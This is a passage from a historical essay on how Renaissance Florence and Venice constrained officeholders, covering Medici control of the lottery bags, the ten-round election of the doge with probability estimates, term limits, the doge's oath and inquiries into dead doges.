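The sindacato outlived the republic. Lo Bartolo's *Nel Mezzo Del Bogliente Stagno* follows Tuscany's judges from the fifteenth century to the eighteenth and devotes a chapter to the review. The Medici dukes had good reason to keep it, since they too wanted to know whether their judges were stealing. But the sindacato could examine only people who had held a post, which the most powerful man in fifteenth-century Florence seldom did.

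### Who filled the bags

Cosimo de' Medici served three terms as standard-bearer of justice in his life, six months in all, and sat on a few commissions. Yet after 1434 foreign princes came to his house to discuss their affairs, which annoyed the officials they had bypassed. Lorenzo dominated the city but never sat in the Signoria, because he was too young each time the notary drew his name. Both men's power came from influence over which names the notary could draw, so neither had to break the rules on terms or reappointment.

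Florence was already preselecting candidates before the Medici came to power. In the 1340s the city sometimes used officials called *accoppiatori* to choose which names went into the drawings. From about 1387 the ruling group also kept a *borsellino*, or little bag, for men it considered especially loyal, and drew half the major-guild priors from it, or three of the eight priors. The registers record fewer draws from the borsellino than from the ordinary bag before the notary found someone who could serve, because there was no point in hand-picking a man whom a *divieto* (a temporary bar on office) would exclude.

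A special bag for three seats still left most of the board to chance, and the draw for September 1434 produced a Signoria friendly to the Medici. A year earlier, the group around Rinaldo degli Albizzi had arrested Cosimo and banished him. The new Signoria took office on 1 September and summoned a general assembly of citizens, which approved a *balìa*, a special commission with wide powers. The balìa met on 28 September, recalled Cosimo the next day and then exiled Albizzi and some of his followers. The Medici had seen how much a board could do in two months, and a hostile one could have exiled them again.

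After a new scrutiny the officials made up new bags. The main register has no names for the Signoria chosen in October 1433, just after Cosimo's banishment, or for the one chosen in October 1434, just after his return. Brown University suggests that both times the rulers may have filled the seats *a mano*, by hand, which amounts to appointment. Nicolai Rubinstein's standard account of the following period, *The government of Florence under the Medici (1434 to 1494)*, describes a system of controls that the family built up gradually. The accoppiatori did much more than fill the borsellino, although not in every year, and new commissions renewed the arrangements as needed. The notary continued to draw names in front of the assembled officials.

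A simple calculation shows how much the accoppiatori could achieve without touching the draw itself. Suppose that a party has the loyalty of one man in five in the bags, and treat the nine draws for a Signoria as independent. The chance that at least five of the nine belong to the party is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{9-k}\approx 0.02.$$

With six drawings a year, the party would win a majority about once in eight or nine years and lose it two months later. If the bag holds 500 names, 100 of them loyal, and the accoppiatori leave out 375 of the other 400, four in five of the remaining names are loyal. The party's chance of a majority is then 98 per cent, though an observer would see a fair drawing in either case.

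A lottery moves control to whoever compiles the pool, unless everyone who qualifies goes into it. Athens had an advantage here, because any citizen could put himself forward for most posts and no committee trimmed the list first. An Athenian who failed his examination knew it and could usually work out who was behind it, whereas a Florentine whose name never came up could not easily tell whether he had been unlucky or somebody had left his slip out.

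Florentines fought over whose names went into the bags. In the Ciompi revolt of 1378, wool workers and other men without recognised guilds rose against the city's leaders. The rebels kept the lottery but added a third bag for the unorganised trades, which they called the people of God. They drew one Signoria under the new rules before their opponents regained control.

The divieto did little to limit the Medici because it applied to families, and they led a party. Padgett and Ansell identify 42 families on the Medici side, connected through marriage, business and patronage. The rule kept Cosimo's relatives off the board but did not exclude his partners or the men whose taxes his family had paid. Both the Medici and their opponents organised to influence the scrutinies, because a favourable vote there put names in the bags for years.

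### Honours without power

Padgett and Ansell argue that the Medici kept drawing names from bags, even though they could decide who sat in the Signoria, because the founder of a regime cannot openly be both its judge and its boss. People accept rules when they believe that nobody designed them for his own benefit. Cosimo rarely spoke in public and seemed only to respond to other people's requests. The drawings suited this manner because nobody appeared to be choosing who held the seats.

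The offices also brought prestige. Serving as a prior was the highest honour open to a family, according to the Digital Sepoltuario, an online record of Florentine tombs, and clans ranked themselves by the date of their first prior. Because terms were short, the Signoria alone had 1,620 places to fill over the thirty years of Cosimo's ascendancy. The short terms were meant to stop anyone from gathering power, but they also gave the regime a large supply of rewards, none of which lasted long enough to be dangerous.

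Herlihy thought historians had been too quick to call Florence an oligarchy. In a 1991 article he argued that the number of citizens seeking office grew "continuously, even spectacularly" from the early fourteenth century to the late fifteenth, while the city's population fell steeply. Padgett and Ansell class 215 families as the political elite around 1433. About a fifth of them first had a member serve as prior after 1378, so the system had still been admitting new families. Contemporaries saw the Medici as champions of such newcomers, and the historian Gene Brucker read much of Florentine politics as a struggle between old families and new. But the recurring surges of new families stopped once the Medici were in power.

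Both findings can be right, because Herlihy counted men and Padgett and Ansell counted families. If established clans put more of their sons, including small boys, into the scrutinies, the number of candidates would rise while the set of families stayed much the same. The number of officeholders also doesn't measure influence, as Cavalcanti's friends had already pointed out. Herlihy's evidence suggests that many citizens had a stake in the system, but it doesn't show that they governed, which is the stronger claim he wanted to make.

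The Medici needed the consent of the wider elite and sometimes had to make concessions to get it. In 1458, according to Rubinstein, leading citizens considered relaxing the electoral controls to get a tax bill passed. In 1480, two years after conspirators murdered Lorenzo's brother and nearly killed Lorenzo, the regime won approval for another balìa by promising tax reform. The Council of Seventy, set up the same year, took over some of the Signoria's powers, so even priors independent of the Medici had less to decide. Rubinstein and the historian Philip Jones disagreed about what kind of regime this was, and Reviews in History describes their debate as the unspoken frame of a 2011 conference on the subject. The evidence seems fairly clear that the lottery helped to keep the leading families content, but by the 1450s no longer did much to restrain the head of the Medici family.

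When the Medici fell in 1494, their opponents created a Great Council of more than 3,000 men instead of restoring an honest draw. It was open to any man whose name, or whose close relative's name, had ever been drawn from the bags for the three greatest offices. A father who had entered his infant son in a scrutiny had thus unknowingly secured him a seat. From May 1495 the council chose officeholders through electors who could not hold office themselves. This directly addressed the problem of men choosing their friends in order to be chosen in return. In 1502, hoping for more stability, the council elected Piero Soderini standard-bearer of justice for life.

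The Medici returned in 1512, with a Spanish army camped nearby, and restored the drawings, with their own party controlling the names in the bags. Their opponents seized the city again in 1527 and brought back the Great Council, which lasted until an imperial army forced Florence to surrender in 1530. Two years later a commission of Medici supporters recognised Alessandro de' Medici as duke and abolished the Signoria.

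## Venice: choosing the doge and enforcing gaps between offices

Venice elected its doge but used lots to pick the electors, whereas Florence voted on names first and then drew its rulers by lot from those approved. The Venetians took great trouble over the choice because a doge served for life, so rotation could not undo a bad one. For most other posts they relied on short terms and on the *contumacia*, a waiting period before a man could hold the same office again.

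The Venetians had learned caution from the early doges, whom crowds often chose by acclamation amid fighting between noble factions. According to *L'elezione del Doge veneziano*, an Italian account of how doges were elected, 29 men became doge between 742 and 1032. Their enemies murdered three, blinded four and drove out eight, and five more gave up the office to save their lives. One died in battle, and only eight died naturally.

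In 1172 the popular assembly stopped choosing the doge directly and named eleven electors instead. From 1178 it named four men, who chose forty electors, and the forty elected the doge by majority. In 1229 the forty split evenly between Marino Dandolo and Jacopo Tiepolo, so the Venetians drew lots, and Tiepolo won. They then added a forty-first elector to prevent another tie. The assembly still approved the winner, but only as a formality.

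### The ten rounds

In 1268, when the Great Council had about 480 members, it adopted the final version of the procedure for electing the doge, which the council used with minor changes until 1797. Members under thirty could not take part.

| Round | Method | Result | Votes each man needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot, from the Great Council | 30 men | |
| 2 | Lot | 9 | |
| 3 | Vote of the 9 | 40 | 7 of 9 |
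| 4 | Lot | 12 | |
| 5 | Vote of the 12 | 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 | |
| 7 | Vote of the 9 | 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 | |
| 9 | Vote of the 11 | 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote of the 41 | The doge | 25 of 41 |

For the first draw, secretaries counted the men in the hall and put the same number of balls into a basin, thirty of them gilded. Each councillor came up when his name was called, and a boy drew a ball for him. When a man received a gilded ball, his relatives had to leave, because no family could have two members on the same committee. A second draw reduced the thirty to nine, although nine men could have been drawn directly from the council. *Electing the Doge of Venice* (Mowbray and Gollmann, 2007) suggests that the second draw was added because 480 balls are hard to mix properly in an urn, and thirty are much easier.

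*L’elezione del Doge veneziano* gives the threshold in round five as eight votes out of twelve, but Mowbray and Gollmann and Molinari's *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (2018) give nine. Nine fits Mowbray and Gollmann's observation that the threshold in every nominating round is three-quarters of the committee, rounded up. The same proportion applied in 1178, when a man needed the approval of three of the four. With committees of these sizes, even four smaller factions together could not outvote the largest one.

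The 41 stayed locked in the palace until they had chosen a doge. Each wrote a name on a slip, and the clerks drew the slips one at a time. If the man named was in the room, he went out while the others discussed him. Each elector then dropped a ball into a covered box with compartments for yes, no and undecided. If the man got 25 yes votes, he became doge. Otherwise the clerks drew the next slip. To stop a leading elector from putting pressure on the others through favours, all 41 received anything that one of them asked for, even a glass of wine. Smith, Crowley and Leguizamon (2020), in *Long live the doge?*, found that elections between 1172 and 1797 took from one day (1741) to 51 days (1205).

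### What the draws did to a faction's chances

Suppose that two factions each support one candidate, and that one of them has a share $s$ of the council. The first nine are in effect a random sample, so the chance that at least seven of them belong to this faction is approximately

$$\sum_{k=7}^{9}\binom{9}{k}s^k(1-s)^{9-k}.$$

The faction needed seven votes to name all forty men of the next committee, and three to stop the other side from doing so. Mowbray and Gollmann also calculated how often a faction with a given number of men among the nine would elect the doge. The last column below combines their figures with the formula.

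| Share of the council | Controls the first nine | Can at least block | Elects the doge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4% | 54% | 19% |
| 40% | 2.5% | 77% | 33% |
| 60% | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| 70% | 46% | 99.6% | 81% |

A faction that won seven of the first nine seats could not lose if it had at least 43 members from different families. The largest committee had 45 seats, so outsiders would hold at most two. The eleven men drawn from it would then include at least nine faction members, exactly the number of votes required.

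The later rounds mattered when neither side had seven of the first nine electors. Mowbray and Gollmann assume that the two factions would then share the forty places in proportion to their strength among the nine, and the next draws would change the balance again. On that assumption, a faction with four of the nine elects the doge 39 per cent of the time, and one with three does so 20 per cent of the time. Both would have lost if the nine had elected the doge by majority. Under that rule, a faction with 30 per cent of the council would have won about 10 per cent of the time, and one with 60 per cent would have won 73 per cent of the time. The extra rounds therefore helped minorities and modestly reduced the larger side's chances.

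The proportional split is a guess about how Venetians bargained, but the estimate of how often they bargained does not depend on it. Mowbray and Gollmann calculate that, more than half the time, a minority of 138 men out of 480 (29 per cent) would have forced the majority to negotiate.

By the same calculation, a briber would have needed about 77 per cent of the council to be 90 per cent sure of electing his man. An Athenian who had bribed 60 per cent of the jury pool could have been practically certain of the verdict, because a jury of 501 closely resembles the pool it comes from. In Venice the first committee had nine men, so a briber with 60 per cent of the council would still have failed one time in three. But this much luck also gave a briber with 30 per cent some chance, whereas he would have had none in a plain majority vote.

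Molinari uses a simpler system with one draw and one vote to separate the effects of the draws from those of the large majorities. Without a draw, a rule that requires four-fifths of 480 votes gives a minority of 96 no power, but a minority of 97 can block every decision, so that one extra vote would be worth a great deal of money. With a draw, a minority's chances rise gradually with its size. In the Venetian procedure, one more supporter would have raised a 30 per cent faction's chance of electing the doge by about 0.3 percentage points. Molinari also proves that in the simpler system a minority's chance of winning never exceeds its share of the assembly.

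The procedure had more rounds than it needed. Mowbray and Gollmann describe a version with seven rounds instead of ten, in which nine men elect 45 and a draw reduces them to nine again, and its odds differ from the original's by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The economist Marji Lines tried to find a logic behind the committee sizes and, as Mowbray and Gollmann report, ended up attributing them to the whims of Ruggero Zorzi, who helped design the procedure. Mowbray and Gollmann think the complexity was useful as theatre, because every patrician spent days showing the others that he took the choice seriously and would accept the result.

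### Bargaining among the forty-one

The calculations treat councillors as interchangeable, but some patricians had far more influence than others. The final draw left eleven men, who could nominate almost anyone, so a famous patrician did not need luck to be among the 41. This made the nominees more predictable than the nominators, who were chosen by lot. De Vivo concludes that the draws gave everyone some chance of taking part in the election, but that the system was designed to guarantee the most prominent patricians a place on the last committee. Its members then negotiated behind closed doors, sometimes for weeks.

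The results support him. Mowbray and Gollmann count 75 doges elected under the rules of 1268, with only 44 surnames among them. Seventy came from families that already had a seat in the Great Council in 1297. More than a third came from thirteen of the 24 families traditionally regarded as the founders of Venice.

The best-known case of manoeuvring dates from 1423. Francesco Foscari, an outsider, received 17 of the 41 votes in the ninth ballot and 26 in the tenth. Contemporaries claimed that his supporters had been voting for a candidate nobody wanted. Other electors moved to Foscari to keep that man out, and Foscari's supporters then switched to him all at once.

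The trick depended on voting on one name at a time. Lines (1986), in *Approval voting and strategy analysis*, studied the Venetian method as an early form of approval voting, in which an elector can support as many candidates as he likes. If the electors vote on all the candidates at once, he gains nothing by hiding his opinion, because approving one man does not take a vote away from another. When the names come up in turn, he may reject an acceptable candidate in the hope of a better one later. The Venetians eventually changed to simultaneous voting, though historians have not established when. Mowbray and Gollmann speculate that the admiral Pietro Loredan, the favourite in 1423, might have won under the later rule.

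Economists have also admired the final threshold of 25 votes out of 41. With three or more candidates, a majority may prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, so that no choice is stable. Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved in 1988 that if voters' preferences are not too polarised, requiring a challenger to win 64 per cent of the vote always prevents such cycles, and sometimes a smaller majority is enough. According to *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* (Coggins and Perali, 1998), the Venetian threshold agrees with Caplin and Nalebuff's formula, and this contributed to the republic's long stability.

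The match is striking, but the patricians of 1268 could not have known the theorem, and Foscari's election shows that the rule did not end manoeuvring. Molinari points out that a high threshold also forces rivals to negotiate, which may lead to violence where clans are hostile enough. She contrasts Venice with Genoa, a similar maritime republic whose stronger clans more than once had to call in an outside power to keep order. On this view, the Venetian rules worked partly because the patricians were already willing to make deals.

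The procedure also seems to have done little to end family succession. Seven of the 43 doges before 1268 came from the previous doge's family, six of them sons succeeding their fathers. Family succession happened only twice in the next five centuries, both times between brothers. However, Mowbray and Gollmann trace the change to the mid-eleventh century, when the Venetians stopped doges from appointing a co-regent. No doge came from his predecessor's family between then and 1268.

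The weakest point in the procedure was the choice of who drew the balls from the urn. Originally a patrician drew them. From 1328 the task went to the first boy whom the youngest ducal councillor met after praying in St Mark's on election day. Anyone could know that time and place, and Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy and sent him there at the right moment, though nobody has shown that one did. Choosing the place at the last minute would have prevented this.

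### Old men as doges

The law set no limit on a doge's term, but the electors could choose someone unlikely to live long. Smith and colleagues argue that the electors did so deliberately. By their figures, the average reign was 13.2 years before 1172 and 7.6 years afterwards. From 1423 the average doge was over seventy when he took office and reigned for 6.6 years. English monarchs who came to the throne between 1268 and 1797 reigned for almost twenty years on average, by Mowbray and Gollmann's count.

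*Long Live the King?* (Smith, Crowley and Lequizamon, 2018), an earlier version of the argument, lists the advantages of relying on age to limit a doge's time in office. A powerful ruler can set aside a legal term limit but cannot postpone his death. The electors can also vary the length of a term, choosing an older man when they fear tyranny and a younger one when they fear invasion. In 1289, when the people were threatening to reassert their right to take part in the election, the patricians chose Pietro Gradenigo, who was 38.

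The date of the change is less certain. If reigns gradually became shorter, comparing the averages before and after any date in the middle of the period would show a fall. Merelo (2023), in *It's a Doge's Life*, therefore used tests that search the whole series for the point where the average changes most. They found a break in 1329, when Francesco Dandolo took office and the average fell by 4.1 years, and no significant change around 1172. Merelo connects the break with the closing of the Great Council to new families, which had taken about thirty years and was just ending. He treats the result as a refinement of Smith and colleagues' thesis, since constant wars in the thirteenth century may have led the electors to keep choosing younger men.

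Merelo argues that a closed nobility had a reason to want quick turnover. A defeated candidate or his family could expect another election within a few years, and waiting for it was safer than staging a coup. A man active in politics for forty years would see about three elections if reigns averaged 13.2 years, and about five if they averaged 7.6. But Merelo overstates the case when he says that the closing reduced the eligible families to two dozen. Mowbray and Gollmann give 206 for the late thirteenth century. The argument works better for the few dozen families that supplied doges.

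Neither study has direct evidence of the electors' motives. Merelo's data contain the years when doges took and left office but not their ages. Smith and colleagues have ages for 78 of the 82 doges after 1172, and these doges were significantly older than earlier ones. But the electors could have had other reasons to prefer old men, who had long records to judge, were perhaps wiser and might be easier to control. The best way to separate these motives would be to test whether the electors chose younger doges in wartime. Smith and colleagues find good anecdotes that they did, but weaker statistical support. Enrico Dandolo, who led the Venetians in the conquest of Constantinople in 1204, was about 85 when he became doge.

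Whatever the motive, the method was imprecise. A few doges died within months, while Dandolo survived for thirteen years. Foscari, elected at 50, served for 34 years, longer than any other doge, before the Venetians forced him to abdicate. He died a few days later. Nobody elected after Leonardo Loredan, who died in 1521, served for more than twenty years.

### Waiting periods

Nearly every other official had a fixed term. According to Merelo, laws of the late twelfth century limited the terms of many offices, from council seats to clerical posts, and barred holders of some of them from returning for a number of years. Florence's *divieto*, a temporary bar on office, also covered relatives, while Venice's *contumacia* applied to a man's own return to the same post.

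As a rule, more powerful posts had shorter terms. The Council of Ten chose three new heads from among its members every month. Its ten elected members served for a year and could not immediately stand again. Senators also served for a year, but the 120 main elected members could return without a break, which gave the Senate some continuity. The procurators of St Mark, who managed the main church's charitable trusts, were an exception and served for life.

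What a waiting period achieves depends on its length compared with the term. If a term lasts $T$ and the wait lasts $W$, one man can hold a post for at most

$$\frac{T}{T+W}$$

of the time, and each seat needs at least $1 + W/T$ men to keep it filled. With a term of one year and a wait of one year, two men can share a seat for life. Twenty men could in this way occupy all ten elected seats on the Council of Ten indefinitely, without breaking any rule about reappointment.

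Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, had once belonged to Venice and borrowed many of its political habits, but it set much stricter limits on holding office. Its highest official, the rector, served for one month and could not return for two years, as Merelo notes, so the republic needed at least 25 men to keep the post filled. It had only a few dozen noble families. With thirty, each would have supplied a rector every two and a half years on average, so a family that missed its turn lost very little.

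Ragusa thus applied to its head of state the kind of limit that Venice kept for lower offices. Smith and colleagues find it puzzling that the Venetians, who clearly understood the value of fixed terms, never imposed one on the doge. They speculate that lower posts gave an ambitious man less opportunity to make himself a tyrant, so a written rule was enough. A rector who served for thirty days also had little opportunity, but he had little time to learn the work or carry out a policy, so most of the power must have lain with the councils around him.

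Enforcing a waiting period required knowing when each man had last held office. Venice's secretary for elections, the Segretario alle Voci, kept registers of the winners. *The Rulers of Venice, 1332-1524* (Kohl, Mozzato and O'Connell, 2009) combines nine of these registers with material from other archives in a database of about 70,000 records of elections and officeholding. Some registers list men by the date of their election and others by the date they entered office. Registers ordered by entry date would have made it easier to tell when a man's term ended and when his waiting period would be over.

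### How patricians got round the rules

The simplest way to influence an election was to ask for votes, which the Venetians called *broglio* and passed many laws against. To keep votes secret, the Great Council voted in silence, boys carried the urns, and the ballots were made of cloth so that nobody could hear which urn one had dropped into. From 1273 a nominating committee chosen by lot selected magistrates. Forty men were drawn from the council, a second draw reduced them to nine, and six of the nine had to agree on a name. But these measures protected the vote only on the day, and patricians spent most of their lives in each other's company. De Vivo attributes the inner circle's power to wealth and networks of patrons and clients rather than experience or wisdom. Results were predictable enough that ordinary Venetians bet on them.

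The *contumacia* barred a man only from the post he had just left, so someone leaving the Council of Ten could move to the Collegio, the steering cabinet that prepared the Senate's business, and return when his wait was over. This allowed a few families to keep returning to the top councils without breaking the rules. Poorer patricians sometimes rebelled, and in 1582 and 1628 the Great Council passed motions that severely restricted the powers of the Ten. It could do this because it had the final vote, but it used that power only in a crisis.

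Some offices were unwanted. Governing a distant town took a man away from his business and could cost more than it paid. In *Rulers of Venice, 1332-1524*, the companion book to the database, O’Connell (2009) gives the example of the governorship of Verona in 1440. The registers list nine men, apparently none of whom served, and a printed list names a tenth, Venier Delfino, as governor. To discourage careless nominations, Venice made a patrician do the job himself if the candidate he proposed could not. Even the dogeship was expensive, since the doge had to pay state expenses himself. Mowbray and Gollmann observe that an unwilling candidate's best defence was to gather a large faction, get it onto the final committee and have it vote for somebody else.

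Refusals of office and short terms also created a need for permanent staff. The secretaries of the ducal chancery were citizens outside the nobility, and they usually worked there for life under a Grand Chancellor who also held his post for life. They recorded what foreign ambassadors said word for word but took no minutes of the Senate's debates, and senators could not bring pen and paper into the hall. A magistrate a month into office would have depended on the secretaries to tell him what his predecessors had done. The secretaries had no vote, which limited what they could do with this knowledge, but they never had to leave their posts for a waiting period. At each coronation, the Grand Chancellor supplied the book containing the oath that bound the doge, and he took it back after the new doge had sworn.

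## Venice: the doge's oath and the inquiry after his death

The Grand Chancellor handed each new doge a book containing the *promissione ducale*, the oath that listed the limits on his power. The oath bound him before he began his lifelong term, and colleagues who changed every year watched him while he ruled. From 1501 the Venetians also examined his conduct after he died, and his heirs might have to pay for what he had done.

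### How the oath began

Early Venetian laws often took the form of promises. Furlan (2024), in *The historical and legislative evolution of the Promissiones Ducis*, traces the word *promissio* to their opening formula, "promising, we promise". At first the assembly made these promises to the doge. According to Pax Tibi Marce's *The promissio maleficiorum of Orio Mastropiero (1181)*, a commentary on an early criminal code, Doge Orio Mastropiero reversed this in 1181 by promising the assembly how he would punish crimes.

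The oldest surviving doge's oath is Enrico Dandolo's, which History Walks Venice's *Chronology of major Venetian state institutions* dates to 1192, though others prefer 1193. Dandolo promised to judge fairly, keep state secrets and carry out the decisions of the Great Council. He also swore not to correspond directly with foreign princes or meddle in the election of the patriarch, the head of the local church. A lecture summary, the University of Padua's *Lesson 15, held on November 17, 2022* (2022), describes the oath as developing into a legally binding text that tied the doge to the decisions of the councils and judges. A council could check a doge's actions against a specific clause more easily than against a general promise to rule justly.

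After Doge Pietro Ziani died in 1229, the Venetians appointed five correctors (*correttori*) to revise the doge's oath before his successor, Jacopo Tiepolo, swore it. Da Mosto (1937), in the chapter *Doge* of his guide to the Venetian state archive, treats Tiepolo's oath as the model for all the later ones.

### What the doge swore

The rules built up over several centuries. Da Mosto lists most of those in the table. The rules on travel and elections come from Giovanni Florio's 2025 article in *Ateneo Veneto* about the limits on the doge's movements.

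| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Letters | He could not send state letters without his councillors' permission, or open incoming ones without councillors present. |
| Ambassadors | He could not receive them in private, or give them an answer his councillors had not agreed. |
| Gifts | He and his family could not accept them. |
| Elections | He could not interfere when other bodies chose officials. |
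| Property | He could not own estates or fiefs outside the state or, for a time, outside the Dogado, the home territory around the lagoon. |
| Family | His relatives could not receive church benefices. From 1473 his sons and grandsons could not be elected to any council except the Great Council. |
| Travel | He could not leave the Dogado without the consent of his councillors and the Great Council. |
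| Display | He could not show his coat of arms outside the palace, or order building work in St Mark's or its square. |
| Resignation | He could not resign without permission. |

Most of these rules stopped a doge from acting alone or unobserved. A doge who opened a foreign prince's letter in private could conceal an offer of money or a castle, and nobody would know there was anything to investigate. Having councillors watch him open it was a check in Grant and Keohane's sense, because he then had to win them over or give up the offer.

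The family rules reduced what a doge could gain, but their main purpose was to prevent the office from becoming hereditary. In 1476 the Venetians also barred a doge's sons and grandsons from the boards of *savi*, the ministers who prepared the Senate's business. They relaxed the rules only in 1763, when they allowed a brother and two sons of the doge to sit in the Senate, without a vote while he lived. Under these rules, the sons of a long-lived doge might spend their best years shut out of politics.

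After 1501 the oath also came to require doges to commission a votive portrait for the palace, according to an article in the bulletin of Budapest's Museum of Fine Arts, *A Szépművészeti Múzeum közleményei 95* (2001). These portraits usually showed the doge kneeling before the Virgin and Child. Cristoforo Cortese had already painted a picture of this type in the 1423 manuscript of Francesco Foscari's oath.

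Venetians joked about how little power the doge had left. A Latin saying quoted by Mastandrea and Pedrocco (2017), in *I dogi nei ritratti parlanti di Palazzo Ducale a Venezia*, called him a king in his purple, a senator in the council chamber, a prisoner in the city and a private man outside it. Da Mosto repeats a popular comparison of the doge to an inn sign, but also points out that he presided over every council and could propose a law in any of them without consulting anybody. When he rose to argue for it, he took off his ducal cap, and all the patricians present had to stand too. He served for life, while most other council members left within a year or so. The patricians would probably not have kept adding to the oath for more than five centuries if the doge had been only a figurehead.

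### Checks on a living doge

The doge's closest supervisors were his own councillors. History Walks Venice records two in the 1170s and four more from 1179, each serving for a year. The doge, his six councillors and the three heads of the Forty, a high court, made up the Signoria, the supreme board of government.

A doge who wanted to hide something had to keep persuading new people. Suppose that all six councillors learn a secret and that each has an 80 per cent chance of keeping it. The chance that all of them keep it is

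$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26.$$

If each new set of councillors also has to know, the chance falls below 2 per cent by the third year. This assumes that the councillors decide independently, which men from allied families would not have done. Still, an official who serves for life has a harder time when his colleagues change every year than when they stay as long as he does.

The Venetians created the Council of Ten after a failed conspiracy in 1310, and it became their highest criminal court. The doge and his councillors sat with its ten elected members. The Ten could judge the doge himself, as they did Marin Falier.

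Falier plotted to overthrow the patricians' government within a year of becoming doge. Da Mosto calls this the only attempt by any doge to rebel against the laws that restricted him. The Ten had Falier beheaded on 17 April 1355, and in 1366 they ordered his picture removed from the series of ducal portraits in the hall of the Great Council. A fire destroyed the series in 1577, and Tintoretto's workshop replaced it. Falier's space in the new series has a painted black cloth with an inscription in gold letters marking it as the place of Marin Falier, beheaded for his crimes. Mastandrea and Pedrocco argue that the conspicuous gap made the system more believable, because it showed that the rules applied to everyone.

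Francesco Foscari's only surviving son, Jacopo, faced trial for bribery, corruption and treason, and died in confinement. The doge stopped attending to his duties, and in October 1457 the Council of Ten forced him to resign at 84. Although a doge could not resign when he wished, the Ten could force him to. The chronicler Marin Sanudo records in *Le Vite dei Dogi (1423-1474)* (2004 edition) that the forty-one electors chose the next doge on 30 October, while Foscari was still alive. Foscari had already moved from the palace to the house he had built on the Grand Canal.

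The Ten executed Falier for treason and removed Foscari because he could no longer do the job, so neither case was an ordinary enforcement of the oath. The Venetians had much less success with lesser offences. In the 1360s Doge Lorenzo Celsi had a kind of small sceptre carried in ceremonies. The resulting inquiry came to nothing, though Da Mosto says it distressed Celsi so much that it hastened his death. In 1625 Renier Zeno, one of the heads of the Ten, publicly rebuked Doge Giovanni Corner for breaking the oath to favour his sons and his brother-in-law. A rebuke was mild, and execution and forced abdication were so extreme that the Ten used each only once, so a doge who took gifts or found a post for a nephew could reasonably expect to stay in office until he died.

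### Rewriting the oath after each death

When a doge died, the city held solemn funeral rites but did not go into mourning, "because the Republic never dies", in the words of *Il Doge* (2025), a guide from MUVE, the foundation that runs Venice's civic museums. The Great Council elected the five correctors to propose changes to the oath, then voted on their proposals. The electors then went into seclusion to choose the new doge, who had to swear the revised oath.

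The vacancy between doges was a good time to write rules for the office, because there was no reigning doge to offend and nobody knew for certain who the next would be. In a council of 1,500 or more, almost every man who voted for a new restriction could be sure that it would never apply to him. The few families that expected to supply doges had reason to want fewer restrictions, but they were heavily outnumbered. Florio interprets the corrections as the wider patriciate repeatedly reasserting its authority over a prince who had to remain a republican.

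Doge Agostino Barbarigo's conduct led to new rules in 1501. He died on 20 September after a controversial reign, and the correctors objected to princely habits that doges had introduced over the centuries and that he had carried to an extreme. On 27 September the Great Council set a fine of 1,000 ducats for any doge who broke the limits on travel. The reform also repeated the bans on accepting gifts and honours and on interfering in elections, and added penalties for breaking them. It required the doge to swear a further oath every year, on the statutes of Venice and in front of the Council of Ten, and set up a new magistracy to examine the conduct of dead doges.

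The travel rule kept changing for another two centuries. In 1597 the Great Council allowed Doge Marino Grimani to stay outside Venice three or four times a year. Grimani died in December 1605, and on the 31st the Council declared that his permission had been an exception. Future doges could move freely only within the city and its districts, and could leave only briefly, for serious health reasons, and as private persons. Florio connects this with the *giovani*, a group of reforming patricians who disliked Grimani's taste for ceremony and whose candidate, Leonardo Donà, became doge a few days later. In 1615 the Council added a penalty to the new rule.

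War led to further exceptions. When the Ottomans attacked Crete in 1645, the Senate appointed the elderly doge Francesco Erizzo to command the fleet, but he died before he could sail. The correction of 1646 stated that any permission to travel was temporary. The Venetians nevertheless elected Francesco Morosini, the conqueror of the Peloponnese, in 1688 while he was still fighting there, and he did not return for his enthronement until January 1690. In 1693 the Senate gave him command again. Two ducal councillors accompanied a doge on campaign, so he remained under some supervision.

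Morosini died in Greece in the winter of 1693–94, and that February the Great Council banned any future doge from holding the naval command. The council argued in the preamble to the new rule that the doge's presence gave majesty to public functions and kept every magistrate to his duty. Florio thinks this was more than a pretext, because power in Venice was spread over so many councils that a doge who never left helped people see where power lay.

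The councils had created two of these problems themselves, when the Great Council granted Grimani his privilege and the Senate put Erizzo and Morosini in command. A popular doge or a frightening war could persuade them to make an exception, and the next vacancy gave them a chance to undo it. But this remedy always came after the fact, and it had to wait until the doge died. The wait was usually short, partly because the electors preferred old men. From Loredan's election in 1501 to the death of Paolo Renier in 1789, 45 doges reigned for an average of 6.4 years. Loredan, however, reigned for almost twenty years, and after Foscari's election in 1423 the correctors waited 34 years for a vacancy.

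The oath kept growing, and from 1595 the Venetians printed it. Grimani's copy had 108 pages, Giovanni II Corner's in 1709 had 165, and the one for the last doge, Ludovico Manin, in 1789 had 301. It grew by under three pages per new doge between the first two copies and by about fifteen between the last two, though these rates are rough because page sizes may have varied. The growth does not show whether doges were behaving worse, because correctors had more reason to add a clause than to remove one, with little to gain from giving a doge more freedom. A text of 301 pages must also have been hard for a new doge to know thoroughly.

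Other rulers toured their lands and received petitions on the way, but the doge had to stay in Venice, so the people of its mainland and overseas territories never saw their prince. According to Florio, the larger mainland towns began to keep permanent representatives in Venice in the middle of the sixteenth century. The patricians who went out as governors received the ceremonial welcomes that the doge could not, and they formed friendships with local families that they kept up after they came home. The restriction on the doge thus passed some of his opportunities for personal influence to other patricians, whom Venice tried to control with short terms, waiting periods and travelling inspectors.

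### The inquisitors on the dead doge

The magistracy created in 1501 became known as the inquisitors on the dead doge. They had to find out whether he had kept his oath, and they could punish breaches. Some accounts date them to Foscari's death in 1457, but Florio, citing the Great Council's register, and Da Mosto both give 1501.

Because a dead doge could not be removed from office or imprisoned, any penalty had to come out of his estate. His heirs might have to pay fines he had incurred, such as the 1,000 ducats for unauthorised travel. They also had to answer for his acceptance of gifts and interference in elections, now that the reform had attached penalties to these rules. The heirs could hire lawyers, but they had to argue the case without the doge's own account of what he had done.

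Da Mosto names two doges whose conduct led to inquiries after their deaths, Barbarigo and his successor, Leonardo Loredan. He does not give the outcome of either inquiry, but accounts of Loredan's life report how his ended.

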